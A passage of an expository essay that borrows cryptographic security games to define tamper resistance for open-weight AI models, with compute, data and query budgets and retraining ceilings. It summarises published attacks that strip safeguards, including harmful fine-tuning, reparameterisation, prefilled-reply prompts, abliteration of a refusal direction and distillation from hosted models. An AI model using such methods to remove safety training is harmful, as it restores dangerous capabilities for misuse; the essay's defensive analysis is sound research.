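# Cryptographic-style definitions of tamper resistance for open-weight AI models

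## Open-weight safeguards and how cryptography states a security claim

An open-weight AI model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model unmonitored on their own hardware. Publishing weights lets outside researchers study the model's internals and lets small companies build on it without asking permission. But a capable model may also contain knowledge that its developer would prefer not to share, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so developers try to remove or block such capabilities before release. Tamper resistance is how well that protection withstands deliberate attempts to undo it.

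A developer whose protection held up in its own tests may also want to claim that nobody with an ordinary budget can restore the capability. This claim covers every attacker with that budget, including those who have not tried yet. Cryptographers have made claims of this kind since the early 1980s, using definitions strict enough that two people can agree on whether someone has broken a cipher.

### What a release gives away

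A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own machines, but it can't recall one that others have downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases to show the difference. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts itself, then went back to the old version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could slow the model's spread by no longer offering the file, but every existing copy would still work. The filters that companies put around hosted models don't help either, because a user who runs the model at home can leave them out.

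The user can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning. Training a model means repeatedly feeding it text, measuring how badly it predicts what comes next (the loss), and adjusting all the weights slightly to lower the loss. Fine-tuning continues this process from finished weights, using a much smaller set of chosen examples. A hospital would use fine-tuning to adapt a general model to its own paperwork, but it is also the standard tampering attack. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

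Developers have roughly three ways to build a safeguard into the weights themselves. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, so that it declines such requests but retains the underlying knowledge. Unlearning targets that knowledge with further training that pushes the finished model towards wrong or empty answers on the dangerous topic. In data filtering, the developer removes documents on the topic from the training text before training starts.

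The evidence so far mostly favours filtering harmful data out of the training set. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute described joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford in which filtering was over ten times more effective against adversarial fine-tuning than defences added after training. The institute also reported that a few dozen training examples and some minutes of work undid fine-tuning methods meant to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, find the record on filtering more mixed. Filtering out a whole field of science seems to last, but filtering for something simpler, such as toxicity, does not, and one implementation of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss.

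A factor of ten compares defences only under the attacks tested. It does not bound what an attacker with more resources could do, and Casper and colleagues don't expect to find such a bound. They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. If they are right, a developer's unqualified claim that a capability is permanently gone is false. An honest claim would state how much compute and data an attacker would need to restore it.

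### The game and the advantage

Cryptographers, too, spent a long time trying to break ciphers and trusting the ones that survived. Bellare and Rogaway (2005), in their lecture notes *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, describe this as a loop in which someone proposes a cipher, others look for an attack, the designer repairs the flaw, and the search resumes. Nobody knows when the loop is finished, and Bellare and Rogaway complain that it is hard to base a science on a famous codebreaker's failure to find an attack. Kamara (2017), in *A Brief Introduction to Cryptography*, says more bluntly that the field has no way to test whether an algorithm is secure. The modern approach is to define what counts as a break before looking at any cipher.

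A definition of secure encryption cannot simply say that the attacker is unable to work out the message from the encrypted text, because an attacker can always guess. If an eavesdropper already knows that the message is either "buy" or "sell", a guess will be right half the time, however good the cipher is. The designer also cannot promise that a break is impossible. Barak's lecture notes on cryptography include a short Python program that breaks every encryption scheme with a 128-bit key and a 129-bit message, although it would take far too long to run in practice.

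*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) deals with the guessing problem by comparing two situations. In the first, someone draws a message at random and the attacker must guess a fact about it without seeing anything, so the best strategy is always to name the most likely answer. In the second, the attacker chooses which fact to guess and also sees the encrypted message. Security is measured by how much seeing the encrypted message raises the attacker's chance of being right, and the encryption is secure if there is no increase.

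Cryptographers call such an experiment a security game. One that they use a great deal comes from Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, the full version of a 1997 conference paper. With a referee added to make it easier to follow, it goes like this:

1. The referee draws a secret key at random and fixes a hidden bit b, either 0 or 1.
2. The attacker submits two messages of equal length. The referee encrypts the left one if b is 0 and the right one if b is 1, and hands back the result.
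3. The attacker may repeat this, choosing each new pair in the light of the earlier answers.
4. The attacker names a value for b.

The attacker's score is called the advantage:

advantage = Pr[attacker answers 1 when b = 1] − Pr[attacker answers 1 when b = 0]

An attacker who flips a coin answers 1 half the time whether b is 1 or 0, so the advantage is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. An attacker who always answers 1 has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, and one who always identifies b correctly has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1. An attacker who answers 1 in 60% of games when b is 1 and in 50% when b is 0 has an advantage of 0.1, and a cipher that allowed this would be considered broken.

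A scheme is (t, q, ε)-secure if every attacker who runs for at most t steps and makes at most q queries to the game's referee has an advantage of at most ε. "Every attacker" means any algorithm that stays within this budget, whatever technique it uses. Bellare and Rogaway call a statement of this kind very strong for that reason: "Nobody said anything about how the adversary operates" ("adversary" is the field's word for the attacker).

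Time and queries are counted separately, even though every query takes time, because an attacker can buy computing power but can't as easily get a bank to encrypt messages of the attacker's choosing. For example, trying keys one at a time against the Data Encryption Standard (DES), for decades the common American cipher, takes about 2^55 computations on average. Linear cryptanalysis takes around 2^44, some two thousand times fewer, but it also needs 2^44 messages together with their encryptions under the same key, which fill about 281 terabytes. Hardly anyone could collect that much data, so in practice the slower attack is better. Bellare and colleagues also count the amount of text the attacker sees, and they include the length of the attacker's program in t. Somebody who wants to fine-tune a dangerous capability back into a model is probably in a similar position, because they can rent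 computing time but good training examples on the topic may be hard to find.

### Asymptotic and concrete security

Goldwasser and Micali's 1984 definition is asymptotic, meaning that it concerns what happens as a security parameter, k, grows. One can think of k as the length of the key. The attacker may use any amount of computation that grows like a polynomial in k, such as k^2 or k^10. The scheme is secure if no such attacker beats the guessing baseline by more than a negligible amount, meaning an amount that eventually falls below 1/k^c for every fixed c. Because the definition contains no concrete numbers, it doesn't depend on how fast the attacker's processors are.

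The asymptotic definition doesn't establish how secure a scheme is at any particular value of the security parameter k. Suppose the best attack on a scheme takes 2^(k/10) steps. That grows faster than any polynomial, so the scheme counts as secure, but at k = 128 the attack takes only about 7,000 steps, which even a very weak computer could run. If the best attack instead takes k^10 steps, the scheme counts as broken, although at k = 128 the attack needs about 10^21 steps, more than most people can afford.

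Bellare and colleagues developed concrete security as an alternative for encryption. It expresses the largest advantage any attacker can reach with running time t and q queries as an explicit function of t and q, instead of measuring safety as the security parameter k grows. They argue that caring only about polynomials is like asking only whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time, when most of the study of algorithms is about how fast it can be solved.

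For a published model, a concrete security claim is close to the only option. An asymptotic theorem describes what happens as models grow without limit, so it would not establish how secure a model of one fixed size is. The developer also has no parameter to increase if attackers get faster. In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) define security games for a related problem, keeping a developer's original weights secret when it publishes a disguised version. They observe that the security parameter of such a scheme is often fixed, for instance by the size of the model.

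### Guessing a 128-bit key

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) has a 128-bit key in its shortest version, so there are 2^128 possible keys, about 3.4 × 10^38. The owner picks one at random, with every key equally likely. The attacker has a message and its encryption, and tries keys until one reproduces that encryption. The probability that t different guesses include the right key is t/2^128.

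A realistic t can be estimated from existing hardware. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent $250,000 on a machine that could find a 56-bit DES key in about 56 hours, or roughly 1.8 × 10^11 keys a second. Suppose an attacker has a million machines that each test 10^12 keys a second, more than five times as fast. Together they could try every DES key in less than a tenth of a second, and in ten years they would try about 3 × 10^26 keys, or 2^88. Dividing by 2^128 gives a success probability of 2^-40, a little under one in a trillion.

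DES also shows how a security estimate can go wrong by assuming too small a budget for the attacker. Bellare and Rogaway calculate that a single fast chip would need about 45 years to find a DES key, then point out that an attacker can run thousands of chips in parallel. Assuming the attacker can afford those chips cuts the estimate from decades to days for the same cipher.

The figure t/2^128 is the success rate of one attack, but a security claim has to cover all attacks. People once tried to strengthen DES by encrypting twice with two keys, 112 bits in total. Exhaustive search would then take about 2^111 attempts. But an attacker can encrypt a known message under every possible first key, decrypt its known encryption under every possible second key, and look for a match in the middle. That takes 2^57 computations, only twice as many as trying every key of single DES, though it also takes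 over a million terabytes of storage. A budget that covers only time and queries would leave out this memory requirement. Using the exhaustive-search figure as the security of the scheme would have overestimated the number of computations needed to break it by a factor of 2^54.

For AES, Bellare and Rogaway give a bound on every attacker's advantage that is close to the guessing formula. The bound is a small constant times t/2^128, with t measured in AES computations, plus another small constant times q/2^128. They stress that it is an unproved conjecture.

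### Reductions, assumptions and keys

For schemes built on a component such as AES, cryptographers can do better than conjecture by giving a reduction. A reduction is a procedure that turns any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to a problem believed to be hard. If the problem is hard, no such attack exists, whatever technique it might use.

In Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme, the receiver publishes a large number n, the product of two secret primes. A sender encrypts a 0 as a random square modulo n (the remainder after dividing some square number by n) and a 1 as a random member of a set of non-squares that look just like squares. Anyone who knows the primes can quickly tell the two kinds apart, but nobody knows a fast way to do it without them. Suppose an eavesdropper has a program that reacts differently to the encryptions of two long messages. If the first message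 is changed into the second one bit at a time, the program's reaction must shift at some step, between two messages that differ in a single bit. If the encryption of that bit is then replaced with a number that may or may not be a square, the program's output gives a hint as to which it is, so the program can be used to detect squares without the primes.

The proof guarantees only a weak detector. If the eavesdropper's program shows a gap of ε between two messages of l bits, the detector is right with probability of about 1/2 + ε/(5l). For a message of 1,000 bits and a gap of one percentage point, that is 50.0002%. This loss doesn't matter asymptotically, because dividing by a polynomial in k never makes a non-negligible advantage negligible. It matters more to anyone choosing an actual key length. Bellare and colleagues point out that a wasteful reduction leaves users with either longer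 keys and slower encryption or less assurance.

Other reductions lose very little. Bellare and Rogaway show that anyone who can recover a cipher's key can also tell the cipher apart from a random function. The proof runs the key-finder and checks whether the key it returns gives the right output on one fresh input. If it does, the function was almost certainly the cipher. The check takes one extra query and one extra computation, and for a cipher with 128-bit outputs the success probability drops by at most 2^-128.

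Every reduction depends on a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that nobody can solve a specific problem within a given budget. Goldwasser and Micali noted in 1984 that complexity theory had not proved even modest lower bounds for a single natural problem in the class generally thought hardest. The belief is supported largely by failed attempts to solve the problem, but the problem is clearly stated, many people have worked on it, and a reader of the proof can see exactly which assumption might be false.

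Another convention specifies what the attacker knows. Goldwasser and Micali assume the attacker knows the encryption algorithm, and Bellare and Rogaway treat it as a rule of the field that methods are public and only keys are secret. This rule is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. One reason for it is that a determined attacker will find out how the system works anyway. Another is suspicion of designers who keep their methods secret.

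Open weights push the principle to an extreme, because the attacker has the whole file and the developer has no key to hold back. Bellare and Rogaway say that secure communication needs some asymmetry, something that only the honest parties know or can do. For a developer who has published everything, the only asymmetry left is in resources. Rebuilding the missing capability has to take more than the attacker has, so the attacker's budget is the central part of the claim. The cipher designer's t becomes an amount of compute, c, and training examples are counted separately as d. Queries, q, matter less than they do for a cipher, since someone running the model at home can query it as often as the hardware allows, but they still count where the attacker needs answers from something else, such as a stronger model behind a company's interface. The attacker wins by restoring a named capability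 to a stated score on a stated test. In the cryptographer's form, the developer's claim would then be that no attacker with compute c, data d and q queries can restore capability X to level T, except with probability ε.

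## Tamper resistance written as a security game

Even if a developer claims that no attacker with a given budget can restore capability X, a critic can dispute what the claim means. If an attack works on the fortieth try, they may disagree about whether the budget includes the first thirty-nine. If the tampered model answers exam questions on the forbidden topic but can't write a coherent paragraph, they may disagree about whether the attacker has restored X. Whoever writes the security game has to settle these questions before anyone attacks the model.

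The game below is a reconstruction that combines parts from cryptography and from papers on tamper resistance. No published definition seems to include all of them.

1. Setup: the developer publishes its training method, including the safeguard, along with a test of capability X and a test of general usefulness. It also fixes two pass marks, T for the capability and u for usefulness.
2. Release: the developer trains the model, making whatever random choices the method calls for, and gives the attacker the weights. The model must pass the usefulness test and fail the capability test, or the developer forfeits.
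3. Attack: the attacker does anything at all with the weights, within a budget of compute c, data d and q queries to outside sources.
4. Output: the attacker hands a referee a working system. It may combine weights, code, prompts and stored documents, up to a stated size and a stated running cost per answer.
5. Verdict: the referee puts fresh questions to the system. The attacker wins if the system scores at least u for usefulness and at least T for the capability, and the attacker has kept to the budget.

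The attacker's score is again an advantage:

advantage = Pr[attacker wins with the release] − Pr[best attacker with the same budget wins without it]

The release is (c, d, q, ε)-tamper-resistant for that capability and those pass marks if every attacker within the budget has an advantage of at most ε.

Most of this layout is standard. *Efficiency Improvements for Encrypt-to-Self* (2020) uses two instructions for the ending: "Require" makes the adversary lose at once if a condition fails, and "Reward" makes the adversary win if a condition holds. In this game, keeping to the budget and keeping the system useful are Require conditions, and reaching T is a Reward condition. The second probability in the formula, the baseline, is less usual. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, explains that when an adversary has to achieve something specific, the definition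 may require only that its chance of success be negligible, with no baseline to subtract. Here, however, an attacker who wants a model with a dangerous capability may have several other ways to get one.

### What the developer has to deliver

A developer could make a model perfectly tamper-resistant by overwriting its weights with noise, as Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out. Nobody would want the result, so the released model has to pass the usefulness test first. (Encryption has a similar rule. The receiver must be able to decrypt, or deleting every message would count as perfect secrecy.)

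The rule matters because safeguards can reduce a model's general performance. Tamirisa's group built a safeguard called TAR by simulating fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusting the model until the attacks stopped working. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the biosecurity version of TAR lowered the score on a general-knowledge exam from 67.3% to 54.7%. The developer would forfeit if u were 60%, but the game could go ahead if u were 50%.

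The probabilities in the game come from randomness in the developer's training run, the attacker's work and the referee's choice of questions. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated one 1,000-step attack on a TAR model five times, changing only the order of the training examples. The five runs were similar for the first 500 steps and then varied much more. An attacker can take advantage of this variation by restarting from the original file as many times as they like. If an attack works one time in ten and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A value of ε therefore means little without the corresponding c.

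### Compute

*GAUGE* (2026), a framework for comparing the resources that different attacks on ciphers need, starts from a "resource ledger", a finite list of what an attacker can use. Here the ledger has three entries, though a developer could add others, such as memory.

The entry for compute, c, counts floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The number of fine-tuning steps is a poor substitute because a step is one update to the weights and can process any amount of text. With 8 passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), a step covers about 4,000 tokens. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of data filtering, used 16 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, which is eight times as much text.

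*Quantifying Shannon's Work Function for Cryptanalytic Attacks* (2010) describes a game in which the attacker starts with a budget, pays for each step of the computation before taking it, and loses if the budget runs out. The strength of the system is the smallest budget with which an attacker can win. The attacker pays for failed runs at the same rate as successful ones.

The compute used to search for settings can add up, because attackers often don't know in advance which ones will work. Tamirisa's group ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks against TAR, varying settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the optimiser. TAR resisted most of them, but less consistently against some unfamiliar learning rates and against methods that train only a small number of parameters. Suppose one run takes 10^17 FLOP and an attacker finds working settings on the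 26th try. Then c is 2.6 × 10^18, including the failed runs. Someone who copied the working settings from a forum would need only one run, so developers shouldn't rely too heavily on the compute needed for the search.

c should also include preparation. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, count training updates and note that a guarantee about compute must also count the compute the attacker used to modify the weights beforehand. In their experiment on a tiny language model after unlearning, a reparameterisation, which changes the weights but not the outputs, cut the recovery time from 280 steps to 25. This was one pair of runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. On a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the same kind of preparation needs a single pass over part of the weights, with no extra training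 or data, so it adds almost nothing to c. But an attacker could also train a model on related text for a week and then advertise a 25-step attack, so c has to include that week of training.

### Data

O'Brien's group argue that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run a few thousand more at little extra cost, but might struggle to find high-quality text on a dangerous subject. Their own attack used 24,453 documents from the makers of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that borders on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make and are deliberately fairly harmless, so a dangerous collection could be harder to assemble. It is still an open question how much the quality of the text matters to an attack.

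So d has to specify what kind of text the attacker holds as well as how much. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles not focused on biology. The models trained on filtered data gained no knowledge of the forbidden topic. But the models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the internal processing of harmful text, quickly lost their protection. A developer relying on circuit breaking alone could not honestly claim that an attacker needs expert material.

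Training on the same text again uses more compute but no more data. The *Deep Ignorance* attack went through its documents twice, for 305 million tokens in total, so roughly 150 million were distinct. Documents count towards d even if the attacker only stores them for the finished system to look up, instead of training on them.

### Queries

The compute entry already covers questions to the released model, so q counts only questions to outside oracles. In cryptography, an oracle is a source that answers an attacker's questions and that the attacker can't run alone.

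An attacker can use a stronger hosted model as a teacher, collecting its answers and fine-tuning the released model on them. Training one model on another's answers is common, and according to Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B*, a hosted copy of Meta's model card, the Llama licence allows it with Llama's outputs. Queries to Llama wouldn't count towards q, since anybody can download it, but queries to a hosted teacher would. The hosted service might refuse requests, charge by the word or close the attacker's account. A claim should specify the teacher as well as the number of answers, because a thousand answers from a model that is accurate on the subject would probably help the attacker more than a million from one that isn't.

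A developer who publishes several versions of a model is also, in effect, answering an attacker's queries. O'Brien's group released filtered and unfiltered models side by side so that other researchers could study the difference, but in the game an attacker who gets both has won without doing anything. Less obviously, a developer might publish a safeguarded model in March and an updated one in June. The attacker can compare the two, and a claim about the March model alone doesn't cover what the comparison might reveal. The developer should say how many related releases the claim allows for.

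### What counts as a win

A badly chosen T can make the game meaningless. Each WMDP question has four possible answers, so blind guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien's group found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. With T at 40%, anyone could win without a model. They responded by removing every question that three other models had guessed from the answers alone, which left 868, and adding a second test in which the model can't compare the options. T should be well above what such tricks score and no higher than the model's score before it had a safeguard, which was 70.5% for the Llama 3 model in the TAR experiments. A single T also doesn't show partial recovery, so a developer could state one budget for T = 55% and a larger one for T = 65%.

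The limits on the size and running cost of the attacker's system are there for a similar reason. Without them, the attacker could hand in a program that trains a new model whenever the referee asks a question. (A program with the restored weights already written into it would win for free, which is a harder problem.)

The game also needs the usefulness threshold u because a tampered model can pass the capability test and still be useless. For example, heavy fine-tuning on exam-style questions could produce a model that picks the right options and can do nothing else, which would be little help to anyone planning a real attack. The threshold matters less for TAR. In the cases where TAR kept the score on forbidden knowledge low after an attack, general knowledge suffered too, so the attacker would fail both tests. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because preserving the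 model's usefulness is the attacker's job. Rosati and colleagues suggest the same usefulness requirement for their recovery bounds, counting an attack as successful only if the loss of usefulness stays within a fixed tolerance.

However, the attacker still has the original file. A system could send questions about the forbidden topic to the damaged copy and everything else to an intact one, and so pass separate tests of restored knowledge and general usefulness. To prevent this, the referee needs longer tasks that each require both the restored knowledge and ordinary reasoning. The usefulness test should also leave out abilities that misuse doesn't require. Otherwise a developer could claim that a model resists tampering because an attack damaged an unrelated ability, such as writing French poetry.

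An attacker may also win with only a prompt. Strictly, this isn't a tampering attack, since it changes neither weights nor activations, and Tamirisa's group leave it out of their threat model. The game includes it because the referee looks only at what the attacker's system can do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that many input attacks also work on closed models, so they are not a special weakness of open weights, but they still matter to the claim. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports tests of attacks that involve no training on three open-weight models, one of them a small Llama model with a "self-destructive" safeguard. Some attacks combined hostile instructions with a pre-written start to the model's reply, and others suppressed the internal representation of refusal. Harmful responses rose substantially, even with safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. If a prompt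 is enough to reach T, the attacker wins at a c of nearly zero. A developer could still truthfully claim that changing the weights is expensive, but readers might take that to mean the capability is out of reach.

The third awkward case is an attacker who puts the missing documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them. O'Brien's group tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, but none of the defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

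In the game this attacker reaches T, so the referee declares a win whether or not the model helped. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with the right search tool could use it directly, so the model probably adds little. The baseline accounts for this, because an attacker without the release gets the same documents and can read them or paste them into some other model. If that works equally well, the advantage is zero. If the released model can combine the documents in ways that other available models can't, the advantage is positive and the developer's claim may fail, even though the filtering worked as intended. The developer could avoid this by banning documents from the attacker's system, but the claim would then only be that the weights don't contain the knowledge.

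### What the attacker could do anyway

The baseline serves the same purpose as Goldwasser and Micali's comparison between an attacker who sees the encrypted message and one who doesn't. It covers everything an attacker could do if the developer had released nothing: guess, download another developer's model, query a hosted model up to the query limit q, or train a new one.

Under this definition, a model released with no safeguard counts as tamper-resistant if an equally capable unprotected model is already free to download, because the baseline is close to 1 and the advantage is therefore close to 0. That makes sense for measuring how much danger the release adds, and O'Brien's group use a similar argument when they say that their published models are less capable than existing open-weight ones. But a low advantage is no evidence that a safeguard works, so a developer should publish both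 the attacker's success rate and the baseline. An attacker who wins 3% of the time against a baseline of 2% has the same advantage as one who wins 99% of the time against a baseline of 98%, but only the 3% figure suggests that the capability is hard to get.

The baseline can also change even if the model doesn't. The chance of guessing a 128-bit key on the first try is always 2^-128, but another company's release could suddenly raise the baseline here from near 0 to near 1, so any claim of tamper resistance needs to include a date.

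### Retraining sets a ceiling

However good a safeguard is, an attacker can ignore the released model and train a comparable one from scratch. So the smallest budget needed to win with the release can't be larger than the smallest budget needed without it, and no safeguard can guarantee more than that. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that attackers won't spend a significant fraction of the compute used in pretraining (the long initial training run), since at that point they could build their own model without safeguards.

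We can gauge how high the cap is by estimating the compute that training uses. A common estimate is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, though the *Deep Ignorance* runs used about 8.3, mostly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. A modest fine-tuning attack on a model with 8 billion parameters might run for 500 steps, each with 8 passages of 512 tokens.

tokens = 500 × 8 × 512 ≈ 2 million

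attack = 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^6) ≈ 10^17 FLOP, or about 2^56

Meta's Llama 3 family illustrates how much training from scratch requires. It includes a model with 8 billion parameters, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the family was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens of text.

retraining = 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 2^79

The ratio of the two is roughly 7 million, or 2^23. Even a perfect safeguard on this model could make restoring the capability take at most about 7 million times as much work as the 500-step attack.

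That is a lot of computing, and a safeguard that came close to the ceiling would defeat almost everyone. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, another hosted copy of the model card, gives the training time of the 8-billion-parameter model as 1.46 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, or about 167 years on a single chip. At the same speed, the 500-step attack would take around twelve minutes.

By a cryptographer's standards, though, 2^23 is small, and the developer can't do much to increase it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key, so lengthening a key from 128 to 151 bits multiplies the attacker's work by 2^23 while adding very little to the owner's. A model's margin doesn't grow with its size, because the number of parameters appears in both estimates and cancels out, leaving 15 trillion pretraining tokens divided by the attack's 2 million. Meta's largest Llama 3 model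 has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, around fifty times as much as the small one. The same 500-step attack on it would also take about fifty times as much compute, so the margin is still about 2^23. For a margin of 2^40, Meta would have needed roughly 150,000 times as much text.

The defender's share of the computation also differs. The owner of an AES key encrypts a block with one fast computation, while an attacker has to do about 2^128 of them. Meta used 2^79 FLOP to train its model, and an attacker with enough training text never needs more than that.

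Often the attacker could spend less, because the ceiling depends on the cheapest model that would pass the referee's tests, whoever trained it. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on selecting multilingual training text, includes estimates for several models with 8 billion parameters, using the same formula:

| Model | Training tokens | FLOP | Multiple of the 500-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 8B | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 | 490,000 (2^19) |
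| Llama 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.3 million (2^23) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 18 million (2^24) |

If a model trained on a trillion tokens can pass T and u, the largest possible margin for the Llama model falls from 2^23 to 2^19. Better training methods will lower it further. If someone has already published a comparable model without a safeguard, an attacker can download that instead. But an attacker with plenty of compute and no large collection of text can't retrain a model, so this limit applies only to budgets with enough data d as well as enough compute c.

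The margin is narrower when a safeguard has already survived a larger attack. The *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on 550 billion tokens, and the strongest fine-tuning attack that O'Brien's group tried on them used 305 million, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Training from scratch would take about 1,800 times (roughly 2^11) as much compute as that attack, so even a perfect safeguard could not have held out against an attacker with enough compute to do that.

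For a filtered model even this is probably generous, since the attacker doesn't need to repeat the whole training run. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 8% of the documents from the main training stage and 9% from a shorter final stage. If those documents were of average length, they came to around 47 billion tokens. An attacker who had all of them could train the model on them with about a twelfth of the compute needed to start over. Nobody knows whether training on this material late would work as well as including it from the beginning, but the filter deliberately removed more than it needed to, so much of the 47 billion tokens would be irrelevant to the attacker.

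## Why "no attacker exists" cannot be taken literally for one published model

The definition in the last section covers every attacker within the budget, including programs that nobody will ever write. For a single published model this makes the claim false, however good the safeguard is. The argument has four steps:

1. Some setting of the model's weights has the capability. If the developer added the safeguard after training, the original weights are one such setting. If the developer filtered the training data, the weights that unfiltered training would have produced are another.
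2. Those weights are a finite list of numbers. With 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the list fills 16 gigabytes.
3. For any finite list there is a program that contains the list and prints it. This program does no training and asks no queries, and it runs for as long as it takes to copy 16 gigabytes, which is less than a minute on a fast disk.
4. The definition counts this program as an attacker. It stays within any sensible compute budget and wins every time.

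So "no attacker within the budget exists" is false for any model whose architecture could hold the capability. This holds even if nobody knows which numbers to put in the program, because the definition depends only on whether the program exists.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't fix the definition, because every model then passes it instead of failing. The program doesn't use the released weights, so it works equally well for an attacker who doesn't have them. The baseline is therefore 100%, and no attacker can have an advantage above zero, so even a model released with no safeguard counts as tamper-resistant.

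### The same problem with hash functions

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256. Digital signatures depend on nobody finding a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. But there are far more possible files than fingerprints, so collisions must exist, and for each one there is a two-line program that prints it. Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that people who call a hash function collision-resistant must therefore mean that nobody knows an efficient program that finds a collision, not that none exists. This is hard to define mathematically because it is a fact about human knowledge.

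AI developers are in a worse position than hash function designers. Nobody has published a SHA-256 collision, but a developer who adds refusal training to a finished model probably still has the weights from before that training, and an attacker could win by outputting them.

Ciphers are better protected, because the referee draws the key at random and a program with one stored key wins only once in 2^128 games. But stored information can still help an attacker. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, studied attacks on P-256, an elliptic curve used in many encrypted connections. The usual attack takes about 2^128 steps, but a program with a table of about 2^85 precomputed points needs only about 2^86 and succeeds at least a fifth of the time. Building the table would take about 2^170 steps, so nobody will do it, but the standard definition counts the steps needed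 to run an attack and ignores those needed to find it.

Precomputed tables cut the search for an AES key from about 2^128 steps to about 2^86. Bellare and Rogaway's conjectured bound implies that an attacker limited to 2^86 steps would succeed with probability of only about 2^-42, so Bernstein and Lange conclude that the conjecture is false for any reasonable choice of its constants. They add that the attack does not threaten AES users, because preparing the tables would take an infeasible amount of computation.

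Cryptographers had already dealt with one version of this problem. A 1994 definition by Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway counted only running time, so an attacker could have carried a table of every possible key without penalty. Their later version also counts the length of the program. That works against a table with 2^128 entries, but it barely affects a stored model. At one operation per bit, 16 gigabytes adds about 1.3 × 10^11 operations, roughly a millionth of the 500-step fine-tuning attack in the last section. Bernstein and Lange recommend a stricter measure, the area of a chip multiplied by the time it runs. This removes almost all the benefit of their tables, because a chip that stores 2^85 entries would be enormous, but it does little against a stored model, because 16 gigabytes fits on a cheap memory stick.

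### Drawing the model at random

The usual fix for hash functions is to define security for a large family of functions instead of one. The referee draws a random key that determines which function is used, and the attacker's program has to find a collision in that function. A stored collision for one function is very unlikely to work on another.

The same approach does not work when a developer treats the random choices in training as the key. The referee would run the training method again and hand over weights that nobody could have predicted, but the attacker's program can ignore them and output its stored model, which is just as capable on the forbidden topic whatever random choices the referee made. A key helps with hash functions because the attacker must find a collision in the particular function chosen, whereas any capable model is enough to win here. The referee could require the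 attacker's weights to stay close to the released ones, but a real attacker has no reason to follow that rule.

Randomness in training rules out some attacks that rely on a stored answer. An attack program could store only the changes that turn the released model into a capable one, which take much less space than a whole model. Changes computed for one training run would probably be useless on a model trained from a different random start, because the two models encode what they have learned in different ways. But the changes might still work if only the safeguard stage is random.

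The referee could also make the capability random by inventing a fictional subject, mixing documents about it into the training data and then applying the safeguard, so that no program written beforehand could contain the answers. This would be a meaningful test of the developer's method, but the fictional subject might be easier to suppress than virology, and the result would not cover the model that people download. Bernstein and Lange raise this second objection to randomised families of ciphers, because people use AES, and a definition for a family of 2^128 variants doesn't cover the security of AES itself. Rogaway makes a similar point about SHA-1, an older hash function, noting that the US standards agency that published it never indicated that it had been picked at random from a larger family.

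### Limiting what the attacker can store

The budget could also include a limit, s, on the number of bits in the attacker's program at the start. If s is well below 16 gigabytes, the program can't hold the whole model, but it could still hold a set of changes to it. Attackers often train a small add-on instead of adjusting all the weights, and an add-on with 7 million numbers takes up 14 megabytes. "Abliteration", a method of editing weights so that a model stops refusing, needs even less space. It usually removes a single direction from the model's internal activations. In the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, that direction is a list of 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes.

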